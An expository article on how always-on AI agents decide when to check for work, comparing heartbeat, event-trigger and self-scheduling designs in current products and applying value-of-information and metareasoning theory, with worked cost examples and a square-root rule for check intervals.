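# When an Autonomous Agent Should Spend Computation Checking Whether to Act

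## What it means for an agent to check whether to act

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a task over time, observing its surroundings and taking actions without a person directing each step. Many of today's agents consist of a large language model, which reads and writes text, and a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. Most of them run only when someone sends a message. A growing number also start work unprompted, for example by sorting an inbox at seven in the morning, or by noticing that a software test has failed and looking for the cause. To do this, an agent has to check from time to time whether anything needs doing. A check is a computation whose purpose is to decide whether to act, and it may include observing the agent's surroundings.

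Checks cost money and most reveal nothing to act on, so an agent that checks constantly wastes most of what it spends on them. But if it rarely checks, it will eventually miss something its owner cared about.

### Sleeping, waking and running

The industry calls these systems "always-on agents", which is slightly misleading because they spend most of their time asleep, according to *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. While an agent is asleep, the model computes nothing and the owner pays for no model use. The wake-up is the moment when an event, such as an email arriving or a timer running out, makes the agent start computing again. The agent reads the event, does the work it calls for, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls one such stretch of work a run, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

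Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* describes an agent that exists continuously but runs intermittently. Of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are computing at any given moment, but the saved records of all 10,000 persist. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on saved state from earlier sessions, however seldom it runs. The survey counts "trigger state", the stored conditions that govern when the agent acts unprompted, as part of this saved state. A reminder that someone set in March can therefore wake an agent in June, even if the reason for it no longer holds.

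To wake an agent reliably, Anthropic recommends an event inbox. Each source of events writes to a durable list, and a separate worker program takes events off the list and hands them to the agent. If the sources called the agent directly, two emails in the same second could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The rest of the harness in this design consists of timers, memory, permissions and an outbox that carries results to the user.

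### Whether to look, whether to act and when to look again

Any such agent must decide whether to look, whether to act on what it sees, and when to look next. These decisions are easy to confuse because a single call to the model can settle more than one of them. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram, keeps them fairly separate. It has a heartbeat, a recurring timer that wakes a language-model agent to check whether anything needs doing.

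According to OpenClaw's documentation, *Heartbeat*, the timer comes due every 30 minutes by default. The harness skips the check if the agent is busy, if the time is outside the hours the user allows, or if the heartbeat's checklist exists but is empty. If there is no checklist at all, the check goes ahead. When the harness doesn't skip the check, it calls the model with the checklist and a short standing instruction. The model may then scan an inbox or a calendar. If nothing needs attention, it replies with a fixed code, NO_REPLY, and the owner gets no message. Otherwise, the owner gets an alert as a message. The timer and the harness therefore determine whether to check, while the model determines whether to act. The next check comes due half an hour later regardless of what the model found.

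Polling means checking at times set by a clock, whether or not anything has changed. A night watchman who walks round a building every hour is polling. He can inspect anything he can walk to, and his employer knows in advance how many rounds he will make, but he may find a burst pipe up to an hour late.

An event trigger is a rule that wakes the agent when a stated change occurs. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can have a task start when a Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a proposed code change on GitHub. The model uses no computation while it waits, but something still has to detect the change, so the arrangement uses little computation only if detection does. Gmail handles every incoming message anyway. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a help page for the company's background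 agent, includes the example of a new food pop-up in the user's city. No such signal exists for that event, so some program presumably has to keep searching.

The wording of a request does not always show which mechanism will be used to fulfill it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request "Let me know when my package is delivered" sounds like an event trigger, but ChatGPT handles it by setting up an hourly check of the user's Gmail.

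The remaining scheme is self-triggering, in which the agent sets its next wake-up time at the end of each run, much as a doctor tells one patient to come back in two weeks and another in a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work this way. When a user asks it to repeat a task without giving an interval, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each run. The delay is short while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. Claude Code prints the delay and the reason for it. Under self-triggering, an agent that fails to set a wake-up time would never run again. If a run ends with neither a new wake-up time nor an instruction to stop, the harness therefore schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and it ends the loop if that run sets no time either.

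Self-triggering does not require a model's judgment. In Cloudflare's sample code for an agent waiting for a video, a one-line formula sets the delay before the next check, adding a minute each time up to a maximum of ten minutes.

Most current products mix these schemes. The table describes these products as their makers documented them between July and November 2026. It includes Hermes Agent. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes Agent's heartbeat repeats one instruction inside an existing conversation whenever the agent is idle and the interval has passed.

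| Product | Timed wake-ups | Event triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, heartbeat | Every 30 minutes by default; every hour with some Anthropic logins | Some finished background jobs; a manual command |
| Nous Research, Hermes Agent heartbeat | Any interval from 60 seconds up | None in the heartbeat itself |
| Anthropic, Claude Code loop | Any interval from one minute up, or the model's own choice | Output from a background script |
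| Anthropic, Claude Code cloud task | Hourly at most | GitHub events; a call from another program |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT tasks | Hourly at most on eligible paid plans; daily on the free plan | Gmail, Slack and GitHub activity, on most paid plans |
| Google, Gemini Spark | Hourly, daily or less often | Emails that match a filter; news on a chosen topic |

The three services that run in their makers' data centres allow at most one timed wake-up an hour and use event triggers for anything more frequent. Only the Claude Code loop routinely lets the model schedule its own next wake-up.

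### How a schedule goes wrong

A schedule can cause three kinds of error. The most common is the wasted check, which finds nothing that needs doing. If the package in the example above takes three days to arrive, an agent that checks hourly will make 72 checks, 71 of them wasted. OpenAI tells users that a completed task can count against their allowance even when it posts no update, because the model has still done the processing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, make the same criticism of research systems that watch a user's desktop and offer help, because the model reads the activity history at every check, even when it then offers no help.

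The opposite failure is responding late or not at all. Google advises against using Gemini Spark's monitors for time-critical tasks such as watching for tickets to go on sale, where an alert is useless once the tickets have sold out. An agent that polls will miss any change that is reversed between two checks. Event triggers can miss changes too. Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events per hour that can start a cloud task and drops the rest until the hour is over. An agent can also check at the right moment but fail to recognise that what it sees matters, and changing the schedule can't fix that.

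The third error is an action the agent's owner does not want. It may be as small as a needless message, but it may also be hard to undo, and the owner of a self-starting agent is often away when it happens. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling sensitive or important tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop the agent from completing something unintended. A model woken with an instruction to look for work may also do work that isn't needed. To prevent this, Nous Research adds a line to every heartbeat telling the agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. OpenClaw's default instruction likewise forbids the agent to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier conversations.

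Checking more often reduces lateness, but it adds wasted checks and gives the agent more chances to do something unwanted. Wasted checks can also cause missed responses. Google notes that a Gemini Spark schedule does not run if the user has already reached the usage limit when it comes due, so an agent that reaches the limit through unneeded checks in the morning may be unable to run a useful one in the afternoon.

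### What a check costs

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check reads 6,000 tokens of instructions and recent activity at a price of $3 per million tokens. Leave out the small cost of a short reply. The check then costs

6,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.018,

or just under two cents. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 such checks a day and costs $0.86. That is a trivial sum for an assistant that catches one important email a week.

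Liu and colleagues report that one released desktop assistant, a research demonstration from 2025, checks every 15 seconds by default. At the same assumed cost of about two cents per check, the 5,760 checks in a full day cost about $104. Running the assistant only through an eight-hour working day would still cost about $35. Checking every 15 seconds instead of every 30 minutes multiplies the cost by 120 and cuts the average delay before the agent notices something from 15 minutes to about 8 seconds. The extra expense is wasted on tracking a parcel but might be worthwhile for monitoring a failing hospital server. A check is worth making only if the expected improvement in the agent's decision exceeds the cost.

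The cost of checking depends as much on how much text the model reads as on how often the agent checks. A heartbeat that runs inside a long-standing conversation sends the model the whole history each time, which is about 100,000 tokens according to OpenClaw's documentation. At the assumed price, this costs $0.30 a check, or $14.40 a day for the same 48 checks. The documentation says that starting each heartbeat in a fresh session cuts the text to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which lowers the daily cost to between $0.29 and $0.72. But without last week's conversation, the model may fail to identify an email as the one its owner was waiting for. Cloudflare suggests a compromise for agents that resume after a long wait. Before pausing, the agent writes a short summary of what it was doing and what to do with the result, and it reads that summary when it resumes.

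Caching further complicates the cost calculation. A model provider can store recently processed text and charge less when the next call begins with the same text, but only for a limited time. In one case Anthropic documents, the limit is five minutes. A Claude Code task that repeats every five minutes would run just after the cache expired, so the harness starts each run 15 seconds early. According to an older page of OpenClaw's documentation, heartbeats can also keep a cache "warm" through idle periods.

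Checking more often can cost less. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and the cache lasts five minutes. The cache always expires before the next half-hourly heartbeat, so each check is charged at full price for its 100,000 tokens, for a total of $14.40 a day. A heartbeat every four minutes and 45 seconds runs about 303 checks a day at roughly $0.03 each, for a total of around $9. The more frequent heartbeat therefore costs a third less despite running six times as many checks, though the fresh session is still far cheaper than either.

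Falling prices make frequent checks more affordable, and Anthropic says they are partly responsible for the recent revival of always-on agents. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. With a cut of that size, the 15-second schedule would still cost about $23 a day for each user, and people are tempted to schedule more checks when each one costs less.

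Anyone who builds or owns such an agent therefore has to ask how to make it check when checking is likely to change what it does, and sleep otherwise. The agent also starts work at hours when nobody is watching, and in some products it now chooses those hours itself. Its builders and owners therefore need to ask what can limit its

 computation and its actions, and whether the people responsible for it can still predict when it will wake, follow what it did and stop it.

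## When a single check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile only if its result changes what the agent does and the benefit of that change outweighs the computation the check uses. When the agent faces one decision and knows the odds, it can test both conditions with simple arithmetic.

### A deployment that may be broken

Suppose an agent looks after a website whose programmers have just released a new version to users. In the past, 5% of new versions were broken. The agent can leave the new version running or roll it back to the previous one. Leaving a broken version running does 100 units of harm. Rolling back a good version does 10, because the programmers lose time finding out why it was rolled back and deploying it again. Rolling back a broken version or leaving a good one running does no harm.

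Without a check, the agent should leave the version alone, because that loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, while rolling it back loses 0.95 × 10 = 9.50. A perfect check would let the agent roll back exactly the broken versions and lose nothing, so it is worth 5. This is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding, not counting the computation used to learn it. No check on this deployment can be worth more.

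Real checks make mistakes. Say the agent reads the error logs, and this raises an alarm for 80% of broken versions but also for 10% of good ones. Over 1,000 deployments, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 broken versions | 40 | 10 |
| 950 good versions | 95 | 855 |

After an alarm, the chance that the version is broken rises from 5% to about 30% (40 out of 135). The agent should then roll back, because rolling back all 135 versions loses 950, while leaving them running would lose 4,000. When there is no alarm, it should leave the version running, and the ten faults the check misses add a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 1,950, or 1.95 per deployment instead of 5, so the check saves 3.05 per deployment before its own cost. If these amounts are dollars and the check costs just under two cents, like the 6,000-token check priced earlier, it saves about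 170 times what it costs.

The same check can also be worthless. If only 1% of new versions are broken, 1,000 deployments produce 107 alarms, of which 8 are real. Rolling back all 107 would cost 990, and leaving them all running would cost only 800. The agent should ignore the alarm, so it gains nothing by checking. With *p* for the chance of a fault, an alarm starts to justify a rollback when

0.8 × *p* × 100 = 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × 10,

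which gives *p* = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Below that point a cheaper check is no help, because the false alarms are what make it useless. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would lower the threshold to about 0.12%.

The check also changes nothing if more than about 31% of new versions are broken, because the agent should then roll back even when the logs look clean. The check is worth most, about 6.40, when the chance of a fault is 1/11, or about 9%. At that level, an agent that doesn't check does equally well by leaving the version alone or rolling it back.

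All of this assumes that the agent responds sensibly to the result. An agent that rolls back on every alarm when only 1% of versions are broken loses 1.19 per deployment, compared with 1 if it had never checked. An agent that overestimates the risk will make the same mistake, so checking can leave it worse off than not checking.

### From information to computation

Ronald Howard published the theory behind this arithmetic in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He considered a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay to learn facts it would otherwise have to guess. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits J. E. Matheson with extending the idea to computation in 1968. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same extension that year as a way to control a chess program's search.

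The extension is less obvious than it looks, because computation supplies no new facts. A chess program that searches two moves deeper only works out more consequences of the same board and rules. A perfectly rational player would already know those consequences and gain nothing from the search. Good therefore distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which accounts for them.

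Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, showed how to calculate the value of more reasoning. Their program assigns probabilities to the answer it would eventually reach, just as it would to an unknown fact about the world. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, doctors may struggle to wean her off a machine she never needed, and she may catch pneumonia in the meantime. There is a threshold probability of respiratory failure above which the ventilator is the better choice. The expected value of computing for a further time *t* is

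EVC(*t*) = E[max *u*(*D*, *p*ₜ, *t*)] − max *u*(*D*, *p*₀).

Here *D* is the decision, *p*₀ is the program's current estimate of the probability that the patient is in failure, and *p*ₜ is its estimate after computing for time *t*. E is the average over the estimates the computation might produce. The utility *u* includes the harm done by waiting. The program should stop and give its advice once no amount of further computing has a positive expected value.

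Horvitz and his co-authors tried this on a medical model with 37 linked variables. Their algorithm computed upper and lower bounds on the probability of interest, and the gap between them halved roughly every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. In the cases they tried, the estimate could cross the treatment threshold well before the calculation finished. Once both bounds are on the same side of a fixed threshold, more computation makes the estimate more precise but can't change the advice. The researchers called these results preliminary and had tested the model with only one piece of evidence at a time.

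When an always-on agent runs a check, it usually both gathers information and does computation. Opening an inbox brings in new facts, and working out whether an email matters takes computation. The same calculation covers both, since each is worth only as much as the better decisions it leads to.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these ideas into a general theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. They applied it to the board game Othello and presented it in a 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of the book, lists two reasons not to perform a computation: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or it cannot make a difference. The second reason rules out the log check when 1% of versions are broken, even if the check takes no time, because its result cannot change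 the decision.

### The decision to compute or stop

Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computing. This value is hard to calculate because finding the best way to continue requires the agent to consider everything it might compute afterwards.

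Hay and his co-authors make the definition exact by treating deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Here the state *s* is the list of results the agent has obtained so far, which is empty at the start. At each state the agent either performs another computation or stops. A computation costs *c* and adds its result to the list. On stopping, the agent takes whichever action looks best and receives

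max μᵢ(*s*), where μᵢ(*s*) = E[*U*ᵢ | *s*].

*U*ᵢ is the true utility of action *i*, and μᵢ(*s*) is its expected utility given the results in hand. The first theorem in the paper states that the value of any policy, meaning any rule for choosing when to compute and when to stop, is

V(*s*) = E[max μᵢ(*S*_N) − *cN*],

where *N* is the number of computations the agent ends up performing and *S*_N is the state in which it stops. The value of a single computation is then the best expected total the agent can achieve if it performs that computation next, minus what it would get by stopping now.

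In the deployment example, stopping at the start has a value of −5. The log check raises an alarm with probability 0.135, and stopping then has a value of −7.04. With probability 0.865 there is no alarm, and stopping has a value of −1.16. The probability-weighted average is −1.95, which is 3.05 higher than the value of stopping at the start.

A useful check can leave an agent expecting a larger loss than it did before, if the check raises an alarm. Whether the check is worth running depends on the expected loss averaged over all the results it could have shown.

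The model applies the same penalty to every computation, although a patient's condition may worsen at an uneven pace while the program computes. It also assumes that the truth stays fixed during deliberation, so it can't by itself determine how an agent should space repeated checks on something that keeps changing. A deadline or a hard spending cap is easier to add, because the agent can include the time or money already used in the state.

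### How many computations can be worthwhile

The value of perfect information limits how much an agent should compute. Hay and his co-authors prove that under the best policy, the expected number of computations satisfies

E[*N*] ≤ (value of perfect information) ÷ *c*.

Computation cannot improve the agent's decision by more than perfect information would. If each computation costs *c* and the agent performs *N* of them, the average total cost is *c* × E[*N*]. Under the best policy, this cannot exceed the value of perfect information, because otherwise the agent would do better to stop immediately. If perfect information is worth 5 and each computation costs 0.50, the agent should therefore perform at most ten on average. The best policy also stops eventually with probability one.

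But there may be no upper limit on how many computations the agent runs before stopping. Suppose an agent must choose between two repairs. One is known to work half the time. The other is equally likely to work one-third or two-thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain repair, and each simulated success doubles the odds that it works two-thirds of the time, while each failure halves them. These odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures.

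If a working repair is worth 1 and a simulation costs 0.006, the agent should keep simulating while the lead is −1, 0 or 1 and stop when it reaches 2 in either direction. After two simulations the lead may well be back at zero, which puts the agent exactly where it started. The paper gives the chance of this as 1/3, but the stated success rates make it 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The argument works with either number. The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, but the lead can return to zero any number of times, and about 1.7% of the time the agent is still undecided after ten simulations.

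An agent in this position may spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. Learning the true success rate for free would gain it only 0.083, the cost of about 14 simulations, yet in rare cases the best policy runs more than 14. Each additional simulation is still justified when the agent runs it, because the money already spent is gone and the agent is still as unsure what to choose. One long, expensive run therefore doesn't show that the agent followed a bad rule. Even a good rule can sometimes lead to a large bill, which is a reason for the owner to set a separate cap.

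### Looking only one step ahead

The simplest approximation is to assume that the next computation will be the last. The agent compares the expected gain from one more computation with *c* and stops if the gain is smaller. Hay and his co-authors call this the myopic policy. It is attractive because the agent never needs to consider long sequences of future computations.

The myopic agent often stops too early, because it can take more than one result to change a decision. In the deployment example, if only 1% of versions are broken, a single alarm raises the chance of a fault to about 7.5%, which is still below the 9% at which rolling back becomes worthwhile. The myopic agent therefore concludes that the check is worth nothing and never makes it. But if the agent can follow an alarm with a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent, two alarms raise the chance of a fault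 to about 39%, and the agent should roll back. Checking once, and again if there is an alarm, cuts the average loss from 1 to 0.46 and requires only 1.1 checks on average. This plan is worthwhile whenever each check adds less than about 0.49 to the loss.

A second check adds more when it is independent of the first. A language model that reads the same log twice may well misread it the same way both times. Checking something else, such as whether users can still log in, would be more useful.

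The myopic policy, which is based on a one-step calculation, can err only by stopping too early. Whenever it continues computing, the best policy does too. Stopping is sure to be the best choice if the myopic policy would stop in the present state and in every state the agent could reach from it.

Hay and his co-authors use these results to find a strict ceiling in one important case. An agent chooses between an action with a known payoff λ, between 0 and 1, and an action that succeeds with an unknown probability. It begins with every probability equally likely and can simulate the uncertain action at a cost of *c* each time. After *n* simulations, one more can improve the expected result by at most

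λ(1 − λ) ÷ (*n* + 3).

Once this expression falls below *c*, it stays there, because *n* only grows. The myopic policy therefore stops in every later state, and so does the best policy. The expression is largest at λ = 1/2, so the agent should never perform more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations. This limit is 22 when *c* = 0.01 and 247 when *c* = 0.001. If *c* is greater than 1/12, even the first simulation is not worth performing.

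The agent choosing between two repairs had no such ceiling because each simulation doubled or halved the odds, no matter how many had come before. When every success rate is possible at the start, each new result moves the estimate less than the last one could have, and eventually no single result can be worth the computation it takes. The ceiling also makes it feasible to calculate the best policy exactly, in time proportional to 1/*c*².

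How much the myopic policy loses depends on the penalty for each computation. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that gathers evidence before predicting which of two things will happen. A correct prediction earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and the agent could deliberate for up to 29 steps, with a penalty for each. The true value of a computation, before subtracting the penalty, lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information, and they estimated it as a weighted mix of the two. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the one-step value alone gave the right answer. When the penalty was 0.001, the best fit relied more on the value of perfect information.

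The learned mixture came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty on computation. It beat the myopic policy by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy used more than one observation. The problem is small and artificial, but the pattern makes sense. When the penalty is high, more than one step of computation is rarely worthwhile, so an agent that looks only one step ahead loses little. As the penalty falls, longer investigations become worthwhile, and such an agent misses more of their value.

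### Choosing what to check

An agent with several possible checks must also decide which to make, and the best choice depends on what other actions are available. Hay and his co-authors give an example with three actions. Action A yields either −1.5 or 1.5, action B yields either 0.25 or 1.75, and action C is a fallback with a known payoff. Checking the actual payoff of A or B reduces the agent's total payoff by 0.2. If the fallback yields 0, the agent should check A first. If the fallback yields 1, it should check B first, even though A and B are unchanged. With a good fallback available, the agent loses much less if it discovers that B is poor, so checking B becomes more attractive.

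So no fixed ranking of checks by usefulness can be right in every situation. Still, in any given state, computing is worthwhile only when the fallback's payoff lies within a certain interval. If that interval exists, it contains the payoff of the agent's best current action. A very bad fallback may be irrelevant, and if the fallback is good enough, the agent should take it without investigating further.

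The paper proposes a "blinkered" policy to improve on the myopic policy without solving the whole problem. The agent considers any number of future computations but assumes they will all concern the same action. When each computation bears on only one action, this assumption splits a choice among many actions into separate two-way choices. If the actions simply succeed or fail, each two-way choice has the ceiling described above. In simulations with 25 actions, the blinkered policy lost less than all of its rivals. The myopic policy stopped improving as soon as no single result could change the choice.

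An agent may also have no sensible starting probabilities at all. For that case the authors derive upper limits on the value of further samples that hold for any payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has sampled an action *n* times, its average is lower than that of the current leader by *g*, and the leader's average is *m*. Then each further sample of the trailing action is worth at most

(2(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*) × exp(−1.37 *g*² *n*).

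With a leader at 0.6, a gap of 0.3 and 50 samples, the limit is about 0.00003. It falls very quickly as the gap or the number of samples grows, so an agent can often rule out further investigation without knowing much about the problem.

Researchers tested this rule in a program that plays Go on a small board, letting it save unused simulations for later moves. Against UCT, a standard method for choosing which continuations to simulate, it won 64% of games when each side had a budget of 10,000 simulations per move. Nobody knew beforehand how to weigh a simulation against the chance of winning, so the researchers tried various stopping thresholds and kept the one that worked. The owner of an assistant has a similar problem in deciding how many cents of computation to spend to avoid missing an email, but can't replay the same week repeatedly to compare thresholds.

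### The cost of calculating the value

The main objection to this approach is that working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. To evaluate the log check, an agent needs to know the fault rate, the check's error rates and how bad each outcome would be, and finding these out could take more work than reading the log. Deciding whether the evaluation is worthwhile raises the same problem, and so on without end. The objection is especially strong for language-model agents, because an agent that calls the model to decide whether to call it has already used one call.

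*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) examines the objection mathematically. It considers agents that can pause to plan at any point during a task, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Longer planning produces a better plan, but it uses power and gives the storm time to get closer. The paper proves that deciding optimally when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, which rules out an exponential increase in difficulty.

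They nevertheless conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical", for three reasons. It takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, so the agent must divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which leads to the regress. Setting up the metareasoning problem may require running the planner until it finishes, which leaves nothing to decide. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of planning will change its plan, which it normally does not.

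The usual reply is to stop the regress after one level and replace the optimum with an estimate that takes little computation. Lin and his co-authors estimate the value of one more round of planning. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each available action, and these bounds fall as it works. They assume that the next round will lower each bound by no more than the last round did, and estimate how likely this is to change which action looks best. If more planning is not expected to change the choice, its estimated value is zero. The computation needed for the estimate grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

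Looking several steps ahead should in theory fix the tendency to stop too early, but when tried, it performed poorly because errors in the predictions accumulated. A crude estimate can therefore be better than a more elaborate one with unreliable inputs.

Another reply is to do the analysis in advance. Horvitz and his co-authors suggested this in 1989 for cases where the calculation is too slow to perform on the spot. According to Furcy's 1999 summary of *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Wefald also stressed the importance of compiling decisions. In the deployment example, with a check that costs 0.30, the agent should read the logs if the chance of a fault is between 1.6% and 30%. A programmer can work out that range once, and the agent then only has to compare the chance of a fault with the two limits. But the rule goes out of date when the programmers become more careful or the logs change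 format. Horvitz and his co-authors proposed that a program could improve its knowledge of its own performance while idle. That made sense on a machine that would otherwise sit unused, but an agent that pays for each call to a model would have to pay for this work too.

The calculation can also include the resources that metareasoning uses. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, a 1990 technical report that appeared online in 2021, Horvitz and Breese ask how to divide limited resources between reasoning about a solution and carrying it out.

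Suppose a repair takes 60 minutes without planning, and every ten minutes of planning halves the repair time. The best plan is to think for about 21 minutes and work for 14, for a total of 35. A technician who always plans for ten minutes takes 10 + 30 = 40 minutes. Calculating the best planning time therefore saves five minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the calculation takes less than that. If the calculation takes the same time whatever its answer, that time affects whether to do the calculation but not how long to plan.

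These replies offer the standard that *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) proposes, which is that metareasoning should take less effort than it saves. This standard is weaker but more useful than requiring an agent to find the best amount of thinking without extra computation, which none of the replies shows is possible. Whether metareasoning saves more effort than it takes is an empirical question.

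### Measured gains

Lin and his co-authors tested their one-step method on a simulated 100 × 100 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal in changing winds. For each version of the task, they compared the cost of following the agent's crude initial plan with the cost of following a perfect plan that took no time to find. The ratio of the first cost to the second is the most any metareasoning could gain.

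| Task | Initial plan | Perfect plan | Ratio | Result of the one-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, price of thinking varied | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat every simpler rule |
| Random winds, price of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat every simpler rule |
| Very expensive starting point | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Did well by moving away before planning further |
| Wind carries the agent off while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little gain; sometimes became stuck |
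| The same, with more ways to recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than with few ways to recover |

The simpler rules included planning for a fixed time at the start and planning at random moments with a fixed probability. Some of these did well, but only with settings tuned to each task. The one-step method did not need this tuning.

When the wind could carry the agent away from the goal as it thought, the best approach was to think very little. An agent using the one-step method usually did that, but occasionally it thought for too long and drifted into unfamiliar territory, where it had no record of how much planning helped. It therefore stopped to plan again and drifted further. An agent looking after a server that is running out of disk space faces a similar danger, because the problem becomes harder to diagnose the longer the agent spends diagnosing it.

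Budd and his co-authors did most of the computation in advance, by training a controller on 10,000 practice problems to decide when a planner should think and for how long. Consulting the trained controller then takes little computation. They tested it on 1,000 new problems. In one task, a robot had to cross a radioactive area and absorbed radiation while it planned as well as while it moved. The controller learned to have the robot make a brief plan, move to a spot with little radiation and do most of its thinking there. The one-step method of Lin and his co-authors can't do this, since it doesn't account for the possibility that the robot could absorb less radiation by thinking somewhere else. Its excess penalty, relative to a perfect plan with no penalty for thinking, was 2.4 times that of the trained controller.

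In a racing task where an obstacle might block the nearer finish line, the difference was smaller: the one-step method's excess cost was 37% higher than the trained controller's. With the best fixed ratio of planning to acting, it was 51% higher. The controller had learned to put off detailed planning until the agent knew whether the obstacle was there. An assistant could similarly find out whether a meeting is going ahead before preparing for it.

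These gains come from simulated problems in which the planner had an accurate model of its surroundings and the controller had been trained on thousands of similar cases. According to Budd and his co-authors, no exact method works for metareasoning problems in general, and metareasoning with an uncertain model remains largely unsolved. An agent managing someone's inbox has neither an accurate model nor thousands of practice runs. The owner may have only a rough idea of how often urgent messages arrive and how much harm missing one would do, and the calculated value of a check can be no more reliable than those guesses.

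## How long to wait between checks

An inbox with nothing urgent at nine may hold an urgent message by ten. When things change while the agent is idle, it must choose between checking now and checking later. One later check covers everything that has happened in the meantime, but the agent responds late to whatever it finds.

### The square-root rule

Suppose events arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, each hour of delay costs *d* per event, and each check costs *c*. An agent that checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* per hour on checks. An event is equally likely to fall at any moment between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is therefore

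*c*/*T* + *rdT*/2.

A longer interval makes checking cheaper and delay more expensive. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*)).

Suppose an assistant's owner receives two important emails a day. Each email costs $0.50 for every hour it goes unanswered, and each check of the inbox costs $0.10. The best interval between checks is √(0.20 ÷ (2/24 × 0.50)) = √4.8, or about 2.2 hours.

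| Interval | Checks, per day | Delay, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $4.80 | $0.25 | $5.05 |
| 1 hour | $2.40 | $0.50 | $2.90 |
| 2.2 hours | $1.10 | $1.10 | $2.19 |
| 4.4 hours | $0.55 | $2.19 | $2.74 |
| 24 hours | $0.10 | $12.00 | $12.10 |

OpenClaw's default 30-minute timer makes the total about 2.3 times the minimum here. An interval that is too long or too short by a factor of *k* multiplies the total by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so being wrong by a factor of two adds only 25%. A rough guess at the rate of events is good enough, because the best interval depends on the square root of that rate. An owner who misjudges the rate by a factor of four gets an interval that is wrong by only a factor of two.

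The square root also limits how much the best interval shortens when checks require less computation. If each check requires 75% less, the best interval halves. The agent then makes twice as many checks, each using a quarter of the computation, so the total computation used for checking falls by half.

Only the product *rd* matters, so rare events can justify frequent checks. If a server is expected to fail once a year and each hour the failure goes unnoticed costs $1,000, the agent should check every 79 minutes, again at $0.10 per check. That is more often than in the example with two emails a day.

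*Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving*, a report to the US Air Force by Cohen, Lesser and Hart, gives the same formula for a simulated forest in which a helicopter looks for new fires. It also describes a proof that equal intervals are optimal when the agent knows only how likely an event is in any given period. A check that finds nothing leaves the agent in the same position as after the previous check, so the same wait is best again.

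Engineers use the formula for equipment that fails silently, such as standby generators. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, points out that it also has the same form as a classical rule for how often to reorder stock. For equipment it is only an approximation, because a machine that has already failed can't fail again before the next inspection. The exact interval solves

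e^(*rT*) − (1 + *rT*) = *rc*/*d*.

If a machine fails once every 1,000 hours on average, and an inspection costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure, the exact optimal time between inspections is 138 hours. The approximation gives 141 hours.

The rule also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm. Cohen and colleagues note that the rule doesn't apply to infections, whose harm grows faster and faster. If harm grows with the square of the delay, the best interval depends on a cube root instead. In the email example, if leaving a message for *t* hours costs $0.50 × *t*², the interval drops from 2.2 hours to 1.5.

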